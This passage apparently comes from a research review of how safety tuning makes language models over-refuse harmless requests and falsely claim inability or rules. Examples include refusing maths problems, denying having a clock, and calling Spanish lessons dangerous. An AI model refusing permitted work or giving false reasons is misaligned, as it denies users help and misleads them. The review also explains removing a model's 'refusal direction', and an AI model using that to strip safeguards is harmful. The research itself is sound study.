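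On these assumptions, detecting a difference of half a point with 80 per cent power takes about seven runs of each version, or 35 for all five. A standard deviation of 1.1 points would raise that to about 76 runs of each version, although a rate near 1 per cent has less room to vary. Several runs per version are practical for small models. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, trained a model with DPO on 465 preference pairs and repeated the training with five seeds.

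One run can be enough for a quantity that barely changes between runs. For example, *What Broke & Why* accepts one run as evidence of how fast a model produces text, if the tester repeats the measurement. The book rejects a single run as evidence for a two-point gain in accuracy from reinforcement learning, and the same standard should apply to a two-point rise in false denials.

### When training changes what the model can do

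Differently trained versions of a model may end up with different abilities, so a task can be feasible for one and not for another. Keeping only the requests that every version has been shown to be able to do gives them all the same list, but it introduces *selection bias*, because the results used to show this are collected after training and may depend on it.

Suppose two versions of a model can both do all 1,000 requests on a list. The version trained without safety examples falsely denies 10 of them. The version trained with safety examples falsely denies the same 10 and another 30, which it denies every time, whatever the wording. The true rates are 1 and 4 per cent. But testers never see the second version do those 30 requests, so they drop them from the comparison. Both versions then have 10 false denials in 970 requests, and the 3-point effect disappears.

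Son and colleagues filtered their questions in a similar way, for a different purpose. They wanted to compare what happens inside models during different kinds of refusal, so they kept only the 213 of 269 question sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended. The filter suits that purpose, but the remaining sets can't show how often the models wrongly refuse, because the filter removed every set where they did.

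Filtering replies can also mean that two models are scored on different prompts. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues averaged helpfulness only over replies that a grader had marked as safe, so that unsafe help would not earn credit. If one model replies safely to more of the difficult prompts, its average includes prompts that the other model's average leaves out. The researchers report safety separately, which readers need to interpret the helpfulness scores.

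The opposite approach, assuming that every version of a model can do whatever one version can, is also wrong. It would count true admissions of a lost ability as false denials and so overstate the effect.

It is better to choose the requests before the versions diverge, by testing which ones the shared checkpoint can carry out, and to use that same list for every version. After training, testers report four groups as shares of the whole list: tasks the model did, false denials with proof that the task was feasible, denials without such proof, and other failures.

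In the example, the version with safety examples would have 1 per cent proven false denials and 3 per cent unproven ones. Its false denial rate on the original list is therefore between 1 and 4 per cent, and the effect of the safety examples is between 0 and 3 percentage points. That range is wide, but it includes the true effect, which the filtered comparison estimated as zero.

To help determine whether a model still has an ability it denies, testers can fine-tune a copy on a few examples of the task. If the copy succeeds almost at once, the original probably still had the ability. But the examples might have taught the task from scratch, so testers should also fine-tune a model known to lack the ability on the same examples and see whether it learns as quickly. They should report this evidence separately, because the copy is no longer the model that made the denial.

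## Controlled fine-tuning experiments

Researchers have trained many matched versions of small language models on different safety data, but they have counted over-refusals rather than false denials. They usually test the models with XSTest, which includes safe prompts that sound dangerous. These experiments can show which parts of safety tuning make a model refuse too much. They provide much less evidence about whether the tuning also makes the model misstate its abilities or rules, because few studies have examined the content of the refusals.

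### The amount of safety data

Meta fine-tuned the same pretrained model on six mixtures of data when it developed Llama 2, released in 2023. Each mixture contained about 900,000 examples of helpful replies and 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of roughly 100,000 safety examples. The model wrongly refused more often as the amount of safety data increased, but even with all the safety data, the rate on ordinary requests was only about 0.05 per cent. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts chosen because they look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for Christmas Crack, a sweet.

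The low rate on ordinary requests is good evidence that this safety data did not make Llama 2 refuse everything more readily. It is weaker evidence about false inability claims, because Meta did not count refusals that cited a reasonable limit, such as being unable to join a video call. Meta may also have left out replies that cited a limit that sounded reasonable but was not real.

Meta also published the six versions' replies to the same prompts. One prompt asked what "sex in a pan", a layered dessert, tastes like. The version with all the safety data replied that it was just a language model without taste buds and could not comment on the taste. The reason it gave was wrong, since a model can describe a food from what it has read, but it may have been right that it could not answer. The version without safety data described a Thai dish of fish or meat, so the model probably did not know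 the dessert.

Another user asked for jokes for a comedy roast. The versions trained with little or no safety data wrote some. With 25 per cent of the safety data, the model replied "I can't satisfy your request, I'm just an AI" and then offered a few milder jokes. With 50 per cent or more, it offered none. Meta presented this change as a success, so the original request may not have been permitted. But the versions with less safety data had written the jokes, so being an AI was not what prevented the others from doing so. The example suggests that safety data can teach a model to word a policy refusal as inability, although it is only one prompt, which Meta chose as an illustration.

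In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran a similar, smaller experiment. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to the same 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and replies. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on each mixture, using the same training settings. Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples were enough to make the replies much less harmful. With 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA 7B was needlessly cautious on more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. It still answered ordinary instructions, and its scores for general quality did not fall.

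In both experiments, safety examples made up about a tenth of the largest mixture, and over-refusal was largely confined to prompts that sound dangerous. Bianchi and colleagues seem to have trained each version only once, and a test of 50 prompts has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. But they found similar patterns in all three models, so the direction of the effect is probably right.

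OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the safety replies in this dataset, and some of them describe rules. For example, the reply to a request for a list of the worst insults says that the assistant is "programmed to avoid using insulting language". If a model trained on this reply repeated it to a historian asking about insults in Shakespeare, it could be citing a rule that its own developer had never set. That would be a false prohibition claim copied from another company's assistant. Bianchi and colleagues did not check how often this happened.

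They did find that the model complied with harmful instructions more often when its safety training examples were questions, such as how to break into a house, than when they were instructions. Its refusals apparently depended partly on how a request was phrased, so it could also refuse a harmless request that is phrased like a harmful one.

### The wording of the refusals

A typical safety reply contains a *refusal statement*, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a *rationale* that explains why the request is harmful. *Refuse without Refusal* tests which part causes over-refusal, using 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. A language model rewrote the replies into versions with only the statement, only the rationale, or both. The researchers mixed each version with 1,024 Alpaca examples and fine-tuned four base models on each mixture, using identical settings.

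The table gives the percentage of safe XSTest prompts that each model answered, first with 256 safety examples and then with 2,048.

| Model | Statement only, 256 | Rationale only, 256 | Both, 256 | Statement only, 2,048 | Rationale only, 2,048 | Both, 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 71 | 39 | 16 | 70 | 35 |
| Mistral 7B | 56 | 75 | 49 | 41 | 68 | 43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50 | 68 | 44 | 40 | 60 | 42 |
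| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31 | 65 | 37 | 20 | 54 | 34 |

Every model answered more safe prompts after training on rationales alone. The effect of adding more safety data also depended on the wording of the replies. Training Llama on eight times as many examples cut the share of prompts it answered from 48 to 16 per cent when the replies contained only a refusal statement, but hardly changed it when they contained only a rationale. Developers therefore cannot predict how much a model will over-refuse from the number of safety examples alone.

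The researchers appear to have trained each version once, so some of these figures might change in a second run, but the main result would probably hold. They also trained the models on 512 and 1,024 safety examples, and in all 16 combinations of model and number of examples, the rationale-only version answered at least 17 percentage points more XSTest prompts than either alternative. *Safety for Whom?* found a difference of at most 8 points between seeds on XSTest.

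Larger and smaller models behaved similarly. With 256 safety examples, Llama 3.1 70B answered 38 per cent of the safe prompts after statement-only training and 75 per cent after rationale-only training. For Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 40 and 66 per cent. The length of the replies did not cause the difference. When the researchers cut each rationale to its first sentence, Llama 3.1 8B answered 74 per cent of the safe prompts.

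Llama 3.1 8B distinguished safe from harmful requests better after training on rationales alone than after training on both parts, so it had not simply become more willing to answer everything. It complied with 2 per cent of the openly harmful requests in AdvBench after either form of training. Combined with the XSTest results, these rates give a discrimination (d′) of about 2.6 for the rationale-only version and 1.8 for the other. On a second set of harmful requests, the rationale-only version complied more often, at 6 per cent against 2, but still had a higher d′, at 2.1 against 1.8. The d′ values are approximate because the study used a stricter definition of refusal for safe prompts than for harmful ones.

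Much of the increase in refusals of safe prompts seems to come from repeating the same opening, whatever its meaning. After training with "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, Llama answered only 44 per cent of the safe XSTest prompts, close to the 39 per cent it answered after training with refusal statements, even though the new opening contains no refusal. Replacing the standard refusal with 15 differently worded ones raised the share answered from 39 to 55 per cent. The model may learn to produce the fixed opening whenever a prompt looks somewhat like the safety examples, and the opening may then lead it into the rest of a refusal.

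A single word can be enough to make a model refuse a safe request. The researchers trained five further versions of Llama on rationales, adding refusal statements only to the roughly 51 replies where the request contained a chosen word. They then tested 50 safe prompts for each word. The version with refusal statements for "shoot" answered 72 per cent of the safe "shoot" prompts, while the other versions answered 88 or 90 per cent. "Drug" and "steal" gave similar results. The apparent effect was largest for "money", where the share answered fell from 60 per cent in the version trained without any refusal statements to 36 per cent. The versions with statements for other words answered 42 per cent of the "money" prompts, so the word itself accounts for only about three of the 50.

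This result could help explain the clock cases. If many training replies say "I don't have real-time access" after questions about the time or today's news, a model could learn to connect that sentence with words such as "time" and "today" and produce it even when it has a clock. This remains a guess because the experiment tested only safety refusals. Researchers could test it with the same method by adding the disclaimer only to training replies about the time, then giving the model a working clock.

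The wording also has an effect without fine-tuning. The researchers gave the base models prompts preceded by five example exchanges, two of them about safety. Llama 3.1 8B answered 81 per cent of the safe XSTest prompts when the safety examples contained only rationales and 52 per cent when they also contained refusal statements. Examples in the prompt, as well as training, can therefore make models refuse more safe prompts.

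The study's judge counted a reply to a safe prompt as a refusal if it contained any disclaimer or ethical warning, even if it went on to give a full answer. Some of these refusals were therefore useful answers with a warning attached, and neither a warning nor a bare "I can't help" is a false denial. The judge agreed well with human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.81), but the check used replies from only one rationale-only model.

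One published reply comes close to a false denial. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the Llama version trained on both parts said that it could not provide information on anything that might cause harm. The rationale-only version gave instructions. If the first reply meant that a rule against causing harm covered balloons, it was a false prohibition claim. The two versions started from the same base model and differed only in their safety replies, so the refusal statements probably caused the difference. One pair of replies chosen for illustration cannot show how often this happens. To find out, the researchers would need to label the models' other replies by the type of claim in each, which would take far less work than retraining the models.

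### When models refuse mathematics

One experiment made a model refuse nearly all school mathematics problems, even though these don't share words with dangerous requests, as prompts about balloons and shooting photographs do. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) propose that models learn to refuse the harmless parts of harmful requests as well as the harmful parts. They call these harmless parts *refusal triggers*. For example, if a training example refuses the request "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?", the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video" are also followed by a refusal, although only the fakery is wrong.

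To find the triggers, they had GPT-4o turn each harmful training request into a harmless one with as few changes as possible. For example, a request for how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for how to open it and retrieve documents legally. They then safety-tuned a version of Llama 3 8B that had already been trained not to refuse. Before safety tuning, it refused 3.6 per cent of the rewritten requests. After training only on harmful requests paired with refusals, it refused all of them. When the training also included ordinary requests paired with helpful answers, it still refused 71.4 per cent.

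Refusals became less common as the requests moved further from the training examples. GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless requests in three steps, dropping more of the original details each time. After the mixed training, the model refused 70.6 per cent of the closest paraphrases, 64.3 per cent of the next and 45.4 per cent of the most distant. This supports the idea that over-refusal spreads to requests that resemble the training examples. But the model still refused even the most distant requests far more often than before the training, so close resemblance cannot be the whole explanation.

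Xue and colleagues also tested mathematics word problems and requests for SQL, a language for querying databases. They compared two sets of harmless training examples, about 22,000 from Alpaca and 248 built from the rewritten harmful requests (labelled "matched" in the table). The table gives the percentage of requests refused. *Prefilled SFT* trains the model on replies that begin agreeably and then refuse, so that it learns to refuse even after it has started to comply.

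| Model and method | Maths, before | Maths, Alpaca | Maths, matched | SQL, before | SQL, Alpaca | SQL, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | 0 | 30.4 | 0 | 0 | 74.1 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, prefilled SFT | 0.2 | 51.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.2 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, reinforcement learning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

These results are the closest in this group of studies to a false denial of a plain, feasible action. Nothing suggests that a rule forbade the mathematics problems, and Llama 3 attempted all of them before safety tuning. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so many of the replies probably included "I cannot".

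These results still do not measure the rate of false denials. A keyword search cannot show whether a reply claimed that the model was unable to do mathematics, cited a rule or gave no reason. The original model attempted the problems, but some of its answers may have been wrong. Researchers could measure the rate by keeping only the problems that the original model had solved and reading the safety-tuned model's refusals of them.

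Llama 3 refused a surprising amount of mathematics given that it was trained on 22,000 helpful answers. Bianchi and colleagues used a similar number of Alpaca examples, and their models kept answering ordinary instructions. This may be because their ordinary test instructions came from Alpaca or resembled it. The Llama 3 model may have learned to answer requests that looked like Alpaca and refuse everything else, since that rule would separate its two kinds of training example almost perfectly. It also refused 57 per cent of prompts from Koala, a collection of ordinary user requests. Alternatively, the refusals may have carried more weight in its training. Xue and colleagues' training method can adjust how much refusals count relative to helpful answers.

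The matched examples would make the simple rule fail. If the training data contain both a request to steal documents from a filing cabinet and a request to retrieve them legally, the model cannot separate the two by whether they look like Alpaca, so it has to use the harmful part. In a further test that supports this explanation, replacing the matched examples with more distant paraphrases raised refusals of Koala prompts from 21 per cent to 55 and then 60 per cent.

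The matched examples reduced over-refusal but did not eliminate it. The paper says they brought refusals below the original level, but its results for SFT contradict this. Llama 3 refused 5 per cent of Koala prompts before safety tuning and 21 per cent after training with matched examples. The model was also somewhat less safe with matched examples than with harmless examples from Alpaca, complying with 8.0 per cent of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench rather than 1.4 per cent. Before safety tuning, it complied with 85.7 per cent.

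The training method mattered as much as the data. When trained with reinforcement learning and the Alpaca examples, the same Llama 3 model refused no mathematics prompts but refused 98.5 per cent of OR-Bench's hard but harmless prompts. The reward came from a rule that checked whether replies were harmful. A penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour, which may have prevented it from refusing mathematics. Because the reward did not come from preferences, the result cannot show how a model trained with RLHF or DPO would behave.

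Xue and colleagues report one result for each version, without repeat runs on different seeds. Ordinary variation between runs would not explain a rise from 0 to 95.8 per cent, but the smaller SQL differences might not recur. The main comparison also lacks a version trained on Alpaca without refusals. Such a version would probably answer mathematics normally, but without it the experiment cannot separate the effect of the refusals from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

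### Examples on both sides of the boundary

Refusals can also spread from one subject to others. *Safety for Whom?* reports an experiment on political persuasion, in which Qwen3-8B had to refuse requests for manipulation or propaganda but still answer factual questions about politics. The researchers generated about 40,000 harmful political requests and had the model write refusals to them, trying again with stronger instructions when it failed to refuse. They then fine-tuned it on its own refusals, without any harmless examples.

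After four passes through this data, the model refused 84.8 per cent of harmful political requests in a test, up from 9.5 per cent. It also refused 74 per cent of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2 per cent. XSTest is not about politics, so the model had learned to refuse far more than political manipulation. The share of other harmful requests that received unsafe replies fell from 26.3 to 0.1 per cent, but the paper warns that this gain cannot be separated from the rise in over-refusal.

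The 74 per cent comes from a single run, compared with the untrained model. It shows what happens after one-sided training, but other safety tuning may not have the same result. *Safety for Whom?* also cites published results for ThinkSafe, a recipe that trained the same model on its own refusals to a wider range of harmful requests. That model wrongly refused only 1.2 per cent of XSTest prompts. The recipes and tests may differ in other ways, so this isn't a matched comparison, but it shows that a model can learn to refuse harmful requests without refusing most prompts that only sound dangerous.

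In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether using harmless political requests in training could make the refusals more precise. They created these requests by changing the intent of harmful ones while keeping the topic. For instance, a request for propaganda about an election might become a factual question about the same election. During training, a penalty kept the model's replies to about 5,000 of these requests close to the original model's.

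They tested the model on 1,539 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. The new examples reduced wrong refusals of harmless requests from 32.9 to 4.2 per cent, but also reduced correct refusals of harmful requests from 91.9 to 87.7 per cent. That is about 443 fewer wrong refusals and 64 fewer correct ones. The examples therefore made the model less ready to refuse (its criterion, c, rose from about −0.5 to 0.3) and better at telling which requests to refuse (its discrimination, d′, rose from about 1.8 to 2.9).

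The experiment used a different set of political refusals, and the improvement was measured on political pairs. It did not repair the model that refused 74 per cent of XSTest. The training and test pairs came from separate sets of requests but were generated by the same method, and the researchers had not fully checked the two sets for near-duplicates. The improvement on requests from real users could be smaller.

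Over-refusal may also depend on which model writes the helpful replies. The researchers compared training on harmless requests answered by another model with training on nearly the same requests answered by Qwen3-8B itself. At the same stage of training, over-refusal on XSTest was 15.2 per cent with the other model's answers and 5.2 per cent with Qwen3-8B's own when one set of refusals was used, and 25.2 and 4.4 per cent with another set. A program had checked Qwen3-8B's answers but not the other model's, so the checking may account for part of the difference. The 10-point gap with the first set of refusals is also only slightly larger than the differences between seeds in this study.

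All these results concern over-refusal. A classifier labelled each reply as a refusal or not, and the study did not count false claims about abilities or rules. The political setting would suit such a count because the researchers wrote the policy themselves. If a model refused a factual question about an election and said it was not allowed to discuss politics, they could show that no such rule applied.

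### Rewarding safe help instead of refusals

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI tested a more basic change, in which training rewards safe help instead of refusal. They trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, with the same architecture, pretraining data and other post-training. They trained one to refuse prompts that seek disallowed help and the other to write *safe completions*, which give as much help as the safety policy allows.

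For each reply in the safe-completion training, one reward model gives a safety score s between 0 and 1, and another gives a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

Suppose a user asks a question about fireworks that could also help someone build a bomb. A full set of instructions might score h = 1 but s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare "I can't help with that" might score s = 1 but h = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. General safety advice with a referral to a licensed professional might score s = 1 and h = 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. (The scores are invented.) Training therefore rewards the model for offering something useful even when it can't give a full answer.

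The researchers tested both versions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each prompt. A language model rated the helpfulness of the safe replies from 1 to 4, where a bare refusal scored 1. Safe-completion training raised the average rating by more than a point on malicious prompts. The gains on benign prompts and those with unclear intent were small but statistically significant. Safety improved on prompts with unclear intent and stayed about the same on the others.

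People also compared the two versions' replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30 per cent; the rest were ties. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion version's replies as safe, against 87 per cent of the refusal-trained version's. On 620 biology prompts related to dangerous research, the two versions were about equally safe, but the safe-completion version scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness.

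This is the most closely matched comparison of safety-training methods on a large commercial model, but it provides limited evidence about false denials. The improvement was small on benign prompts, where a denial could be false, and largest on malicious prompts, where a refusal is usually correct. The error bars cover variation between prompts, and the paper reports no results from repeated training runs.

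The new reward also does not directly penalise a false reason. If a model says it has no access to a chemistry database when it does, the reply is safe and may still score fairly high on helpfulness if it suggests other sources. The helpfulness grader receives the prompt and the final reply, which may not show what tools the model had. Safe-completion training could therefore reduce bare refusals but leave some false claims of inability. The researchers could test this by giving both versions the same tools and counting how often each one denied having them.

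### Training models to admit real limits

Developers also train models to say what they cannot do. This could produce false inability claims more directly than safety examples, which teach a model what it should not do. In the clearest evidence so far, Shi and colleagues used paired examples to train an image-editing model, which learned to refuse most infeasible edits while refusing only 0.8 per cent of feasible ones.

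That is a small drawback given that the model recognised most of the impossible requests, and much less than the over-refusal that followed one-sided training on political requests. The pairs are a likely reason for the difference, since they showed the model nearly identical requests with opposite answers. But the experiments used different models and tasks, and Shi and colleagues trained each version only once.

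Even the 0.8 per cent may include edits that the model could not have made, and the figure covers only images. A developer training an assistant to use tools would need to include the same requests both with and without the necessary tool. If the tool were always missing in the training data, the assistant could learn to say "I have no calendar access" whenever someone mentions a calendar.

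## Whether "I cannot" and "I should not" share a mechanism inside the model

How much we can learn about false denials from the experiments on over-refusal depends partly on how a model produces refusals internally. A model might use the same internal signal to decline harmful requests and to say that it lacks an ability. Safety tuning that strengthened this signal could then produce more claims of inability, including false ones. If the signals are separate, safety tuning could change one without affecting the other, and a rise in over-refusal would be poor evidence of a rise in false denials.

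Researchers can look for these signals in open models because they can read and change the *activations*, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The model computes them in layers, each working on the output of the one before. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every word or part of a word, and researchers treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

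### The refusal direction and its removal

Arditi and colleagues introduced the standard method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Researchers record a model's activations at the end of prompts it refuses and prompts it answers. They average each group and subtract:

r = average for refused prompts − average for answered prompts

This difference is the *refusal direction*. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, which has the same direction and a length of 1. To remove the direction from an activation h, researchers subtract the part of h that lies along it:

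h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the average was (5, 5) for refused prompts and (2, 1) for answered ones. Then r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). For the average refused prompt, h · r̂ is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7, and subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) from (5, 5) leaves (0.8, −0.6). For the average answered prompt, h · r̂ is 2, and subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from (2, 1) also leaves (0.8, −0.6). The two averages are now identical, so later layers have less information indicating that the model should refuse. Researchers can also add a multiple of r̂, which makes the model refuse more.

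Researchers compare two kinds of refusal by calculating a direction for each and taking the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. If the cosine is c, removing one direction leaves √(1 − c²) of the other's length. With a cosine of 0.75, about two-thirds of the second direction remains, so one kind of refusal may persist after the other's direction is removed, even if the two have much in common.

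### The same question with two reasons to refuse

Son and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of refusal. In their example, one user asks for the phone number of Sarah Johnson, who lives in the same building, which the assistant should withhold to protect her privacy. Another asks for the number of Zane Carter, a character in a novel, which the assistant can't supply because it doesn't exist. Each question has a harmless counterpart with almost the same wording, one about the building's management office and the other about the Library of Congress.

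The researchers built 213 such sets of four questions, covering 20 subjects from document forgery to medical advice. The questions in each set share a subject and a format, so differences in the activations should mostly reflect the reason for refusing.

They studied Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. These models may have learned the two kinds of refusal at different stages of training, which could make the refusals differ inside the model. To control for this, they also trained a version of each model on both kinds under the same protocol, knowledge refusals first, then safety refusals. The main results were similar with and without this extra training.

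At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. This is a large overlap, since two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would have a cosine near zero. The researchers also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between them. This follows geometrically from the cosine, so it is not additional evidence of a common mechanism.

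The overlap was uneven. A simple classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their harmless counterparts also separated knowledge refusals from theirs, with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy. A classifier trained on the knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on the safety ones, where guessing would give 50. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely mainly on the shared signal, while knowledge refusals depend more on a separate check of whether the question has an answer. But the knowledge questions, unlike their counterparts, also name something invented. The second classifier may simply have learned to spot unfamiliar names, which wouldn't help with a question about a real neighbour.

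The two kinds of refusal diverged most clearly in the last layers. There, the shared direction made words such as "sorry" more likely and "sure" less likely. The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why.

This account would help explain how a model could give a false reason for refusing, but the evidence for the order of the steps is weaker than the evidence for the overlap. The uneven transfer between classifiers already appears in early layers, so the model may distinguish the two kinds of refusal before it commits to refusing. The researchers also seem to have measured the late divergence without correcting for activation size, which usually grows from layer to layer.

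Adding either direction to the activations made the models refuse more of the harmless questions, with a strong effect in Llama and a weak one in Gemma. A stronger safety signal can therefore make a model refuse a question it could answer. However, the "cannot" refusals in this study concern facts that do not exist or that nobody can check. None concerns a missing tool, and all the refusals used to find the directions were correct, so the study doesn't show what happens inside a model that denies having a clock.

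### Safety tuning and trivia questions

The same study contains more direct evidence that safety tuning can affect other kinds of refusal. While choosing a training method, Son and colleagues also tested models that had received only safety tuning, using FalseReject, a method meant to teach models to refuse unsafe requests without refusing safe ones. The table shows how often the models refused trivia questions, answered them correctly, and refused the safe prompts in XSTest.

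| Model | Trivia refused, before (%) | Trivia refused, after (%) | Trivia correct, before (%) | Trivia correct, after (%) | Safe prompts refused, before (%) | Safe prompts refused, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 17.2 | 32.3 | 63.1 | 48.5 | 26.4 | 12.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5 | 40.0 | 45.3 | 39.5 | 35.3 | 20.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.2 | 41.9 | 68.2 | 45.5 | 82.8 | 79.6 |

Safety tuning reduced over-refusal of safe prompts in all three models, as intended, but the models refused far more trivia questions than before. Anyone who measured only over-refusal on XSTest would have concluded that the training made the models more willing to answer harmless requests.

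Some of the new refusals may have been false denials, in which the tuned model said it did not know an answer it could still have given. Llama's share of wrong answers hardly changed, at 19.8 per cent before the training and 19.2 per cent after, so the rise in refusals was matched almost entirely by a fall in correct answers.

But the tuned models may also have lost some of their knowledge. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, Llama's score fell by 5.5 points and Gemma's by 14.5. Qwen's fell by only 1.5 points, yet its refusal rate on the trivia questions rose by 15.5 points, so lost knowledge is a less likely explanation there. The study doesn't report what reasons the models gave for refusing. It also doesn't include a version trained for as long on ordinary data, which might have changed in the same way. Gemma's figures need particular caution because the original model refused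 a larger share of XSTest's safe prompts than of its unsafe ones.

Spillover can apparently happen in the opposite direction too. Training only on knowledge refusals raised over-refusal of safe prompts from 26 to 60 per cent in Llama and from 35 to 55 per cent in Qwen, although it fell in Gemma. As with the mathematics refusals, researchers would have to read the replies to find out how many were false denials.

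### Refusals about missing abilities

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 groups of prompts, including several kinds of harmful request, incomplete questions, and "unsupported" requests, such as those for an ability the model lacks. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between the groups' refusal directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for missing abilities or missing information.

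These cosines are lower than those from the matched questions, perhaps because the groups came from different datasets and differed in subject and wording. The true overlap between "cannot" and "should not" could therefore be higher than Joad and colleagues measured. Son and colleagues also reported the layer where the overlap was greatest, which may explain part of the gap.

Adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse much more, whether or not the request was harmful. With the "unsupported" direction, Gemma refused 98 per cent of the requests it should have refused and 97 per cent of the harmless ones. Which direction was added mainly affected the wording of the refusals. With the "unsupported" direction, models tended to say that a request was impossible, while safety directions produced more talk of harm and illegality. Researchers can therefore induce something close to a false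 inability claim, but this doesn't show that ordinary training does the same.

Removing directions gave more mixed results. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, most safety refusals disappeared, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of prompts about missing abilities and missing information. In a second test, which used refusals from a mixed pool of prompts, removing the main safety direction reversed only 2 to 14 per cent of refusals, depending on the model. Removing a direction averaged over all 11 groups reversed 70 to 87 per cent. It is hard to reconcile the safety direction's small effect in this test with its large effect on safety refusals in the first. Even so, both tests suggest that different refusals share a component that the safety direction only partly captures.

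The separation was clearer in a small experiment in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026), which studied how Gemma 2 9B refuses harmful requests and requests to reveal its own instructions. The experiment used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations into many simpler features, to find the features associated with each kind of refusal. Switching off 250 harm-related features reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 55 per cent but left refusals to reveal instructions at 100 per cent. Switching off 250 features related to questions about the model itself reduced refusals to reveal instructions to 35 per cent, while the model still refused 95 per cent of harmful requests.

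These percentages are rough because there were only 10 to 20 prompts of each kind. The drop to 35 per cent also overstates the change, because the model mostly moved from formal refusals to evasive replies and rarely revealed anything. The features for questions about the model may therefore control the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse.

The researchers then turned on each set of features while the model answered 50 harmless questions. The harm-related features caused eight refusals. In one, the model gave a false reason, saying that it couldn't explain how to learn Spanish because learning a language was potentially dangerous. The features for questions about the model itself caused seven refusals. In one, the model answered the same question by saying that a language model cannot personally learn, which may be true but is irrelevant, since the user had not asked the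 model to learn Spanish. Random features caused no refusals in 150 attempts.

In a further test, adding the harm direction changed the model's stated reason for refusing to reveal its instructions, but the model still refused. Its use of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from about 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size did not produce this rise. A model's stated reason therefore does not reliably show why it refused, and safety tuning could make false reasons more common even if the number of refusals stayed the same.

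Refusals can also come from a model's instructions. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, told two models to refuse everything, including a question about how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Removing one direction stopped most refusals of harmful requests. But removing even five directions, derived from general examples of refusing and agreeing, did not reliably stop refusals caused by the instruction. If a deployer's instructions lead a model to deny something it can do, a safety direction may do little to explain the denial.

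### Over-refusal depends on the task

Even over-refusals do not all seem to share one direction. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B ordinary tasks involving alarming text, such as classifying the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" as positive or negative.

In the middle layers, the activations clustered by task. The prompts that the model wrongly refused were close to the prompts it answered for the same task and did not form a separate group. The over-refusal direction also varied between tasks. Its cosine similarity with the direction for harmful requests was 0.41 at one of the layers that best separated harmful from harmless prompts.

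Removing the direction for harmful requests reduced over-refusal from 55 to 25 per cent, but reduced correct refusals of harmful requests even more, from 65 to 20 per cent. A more precise method, which adjusted the activations separately for each task, reduced over-refusal to zero but still removed more than half of the correct refusals, leaving them at 30 per cent.

The original set of tasks produced only 48 over-refusals, 28 in translation and 20 in sentiment analysis, which is limited evidence about how much the directions vary. The two methods may also differ in more than the direction they use. If the pattern holds, though, results about over-refusal on one task may not apply to another harmless task, and would be even less likely to apply to a model that wrongly says it has no clock.

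### A default "can't answer"

Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a mechanism that could make a model falsely claim it can't do something, without any safety signal. According to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tends to refuse by default, but features for familiar names suppress this tendency. The model therefore answers questions about a famous athlete but says it can't answer when the name is unfamiliar.

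Such a mechanism can fail in two ways. If the familiarity signal is too strong, the model may invent facts about someone it barely recognises. If the signal is too weak, the model may make a false denial, saying that it cannot answer a question when it knows the answer.

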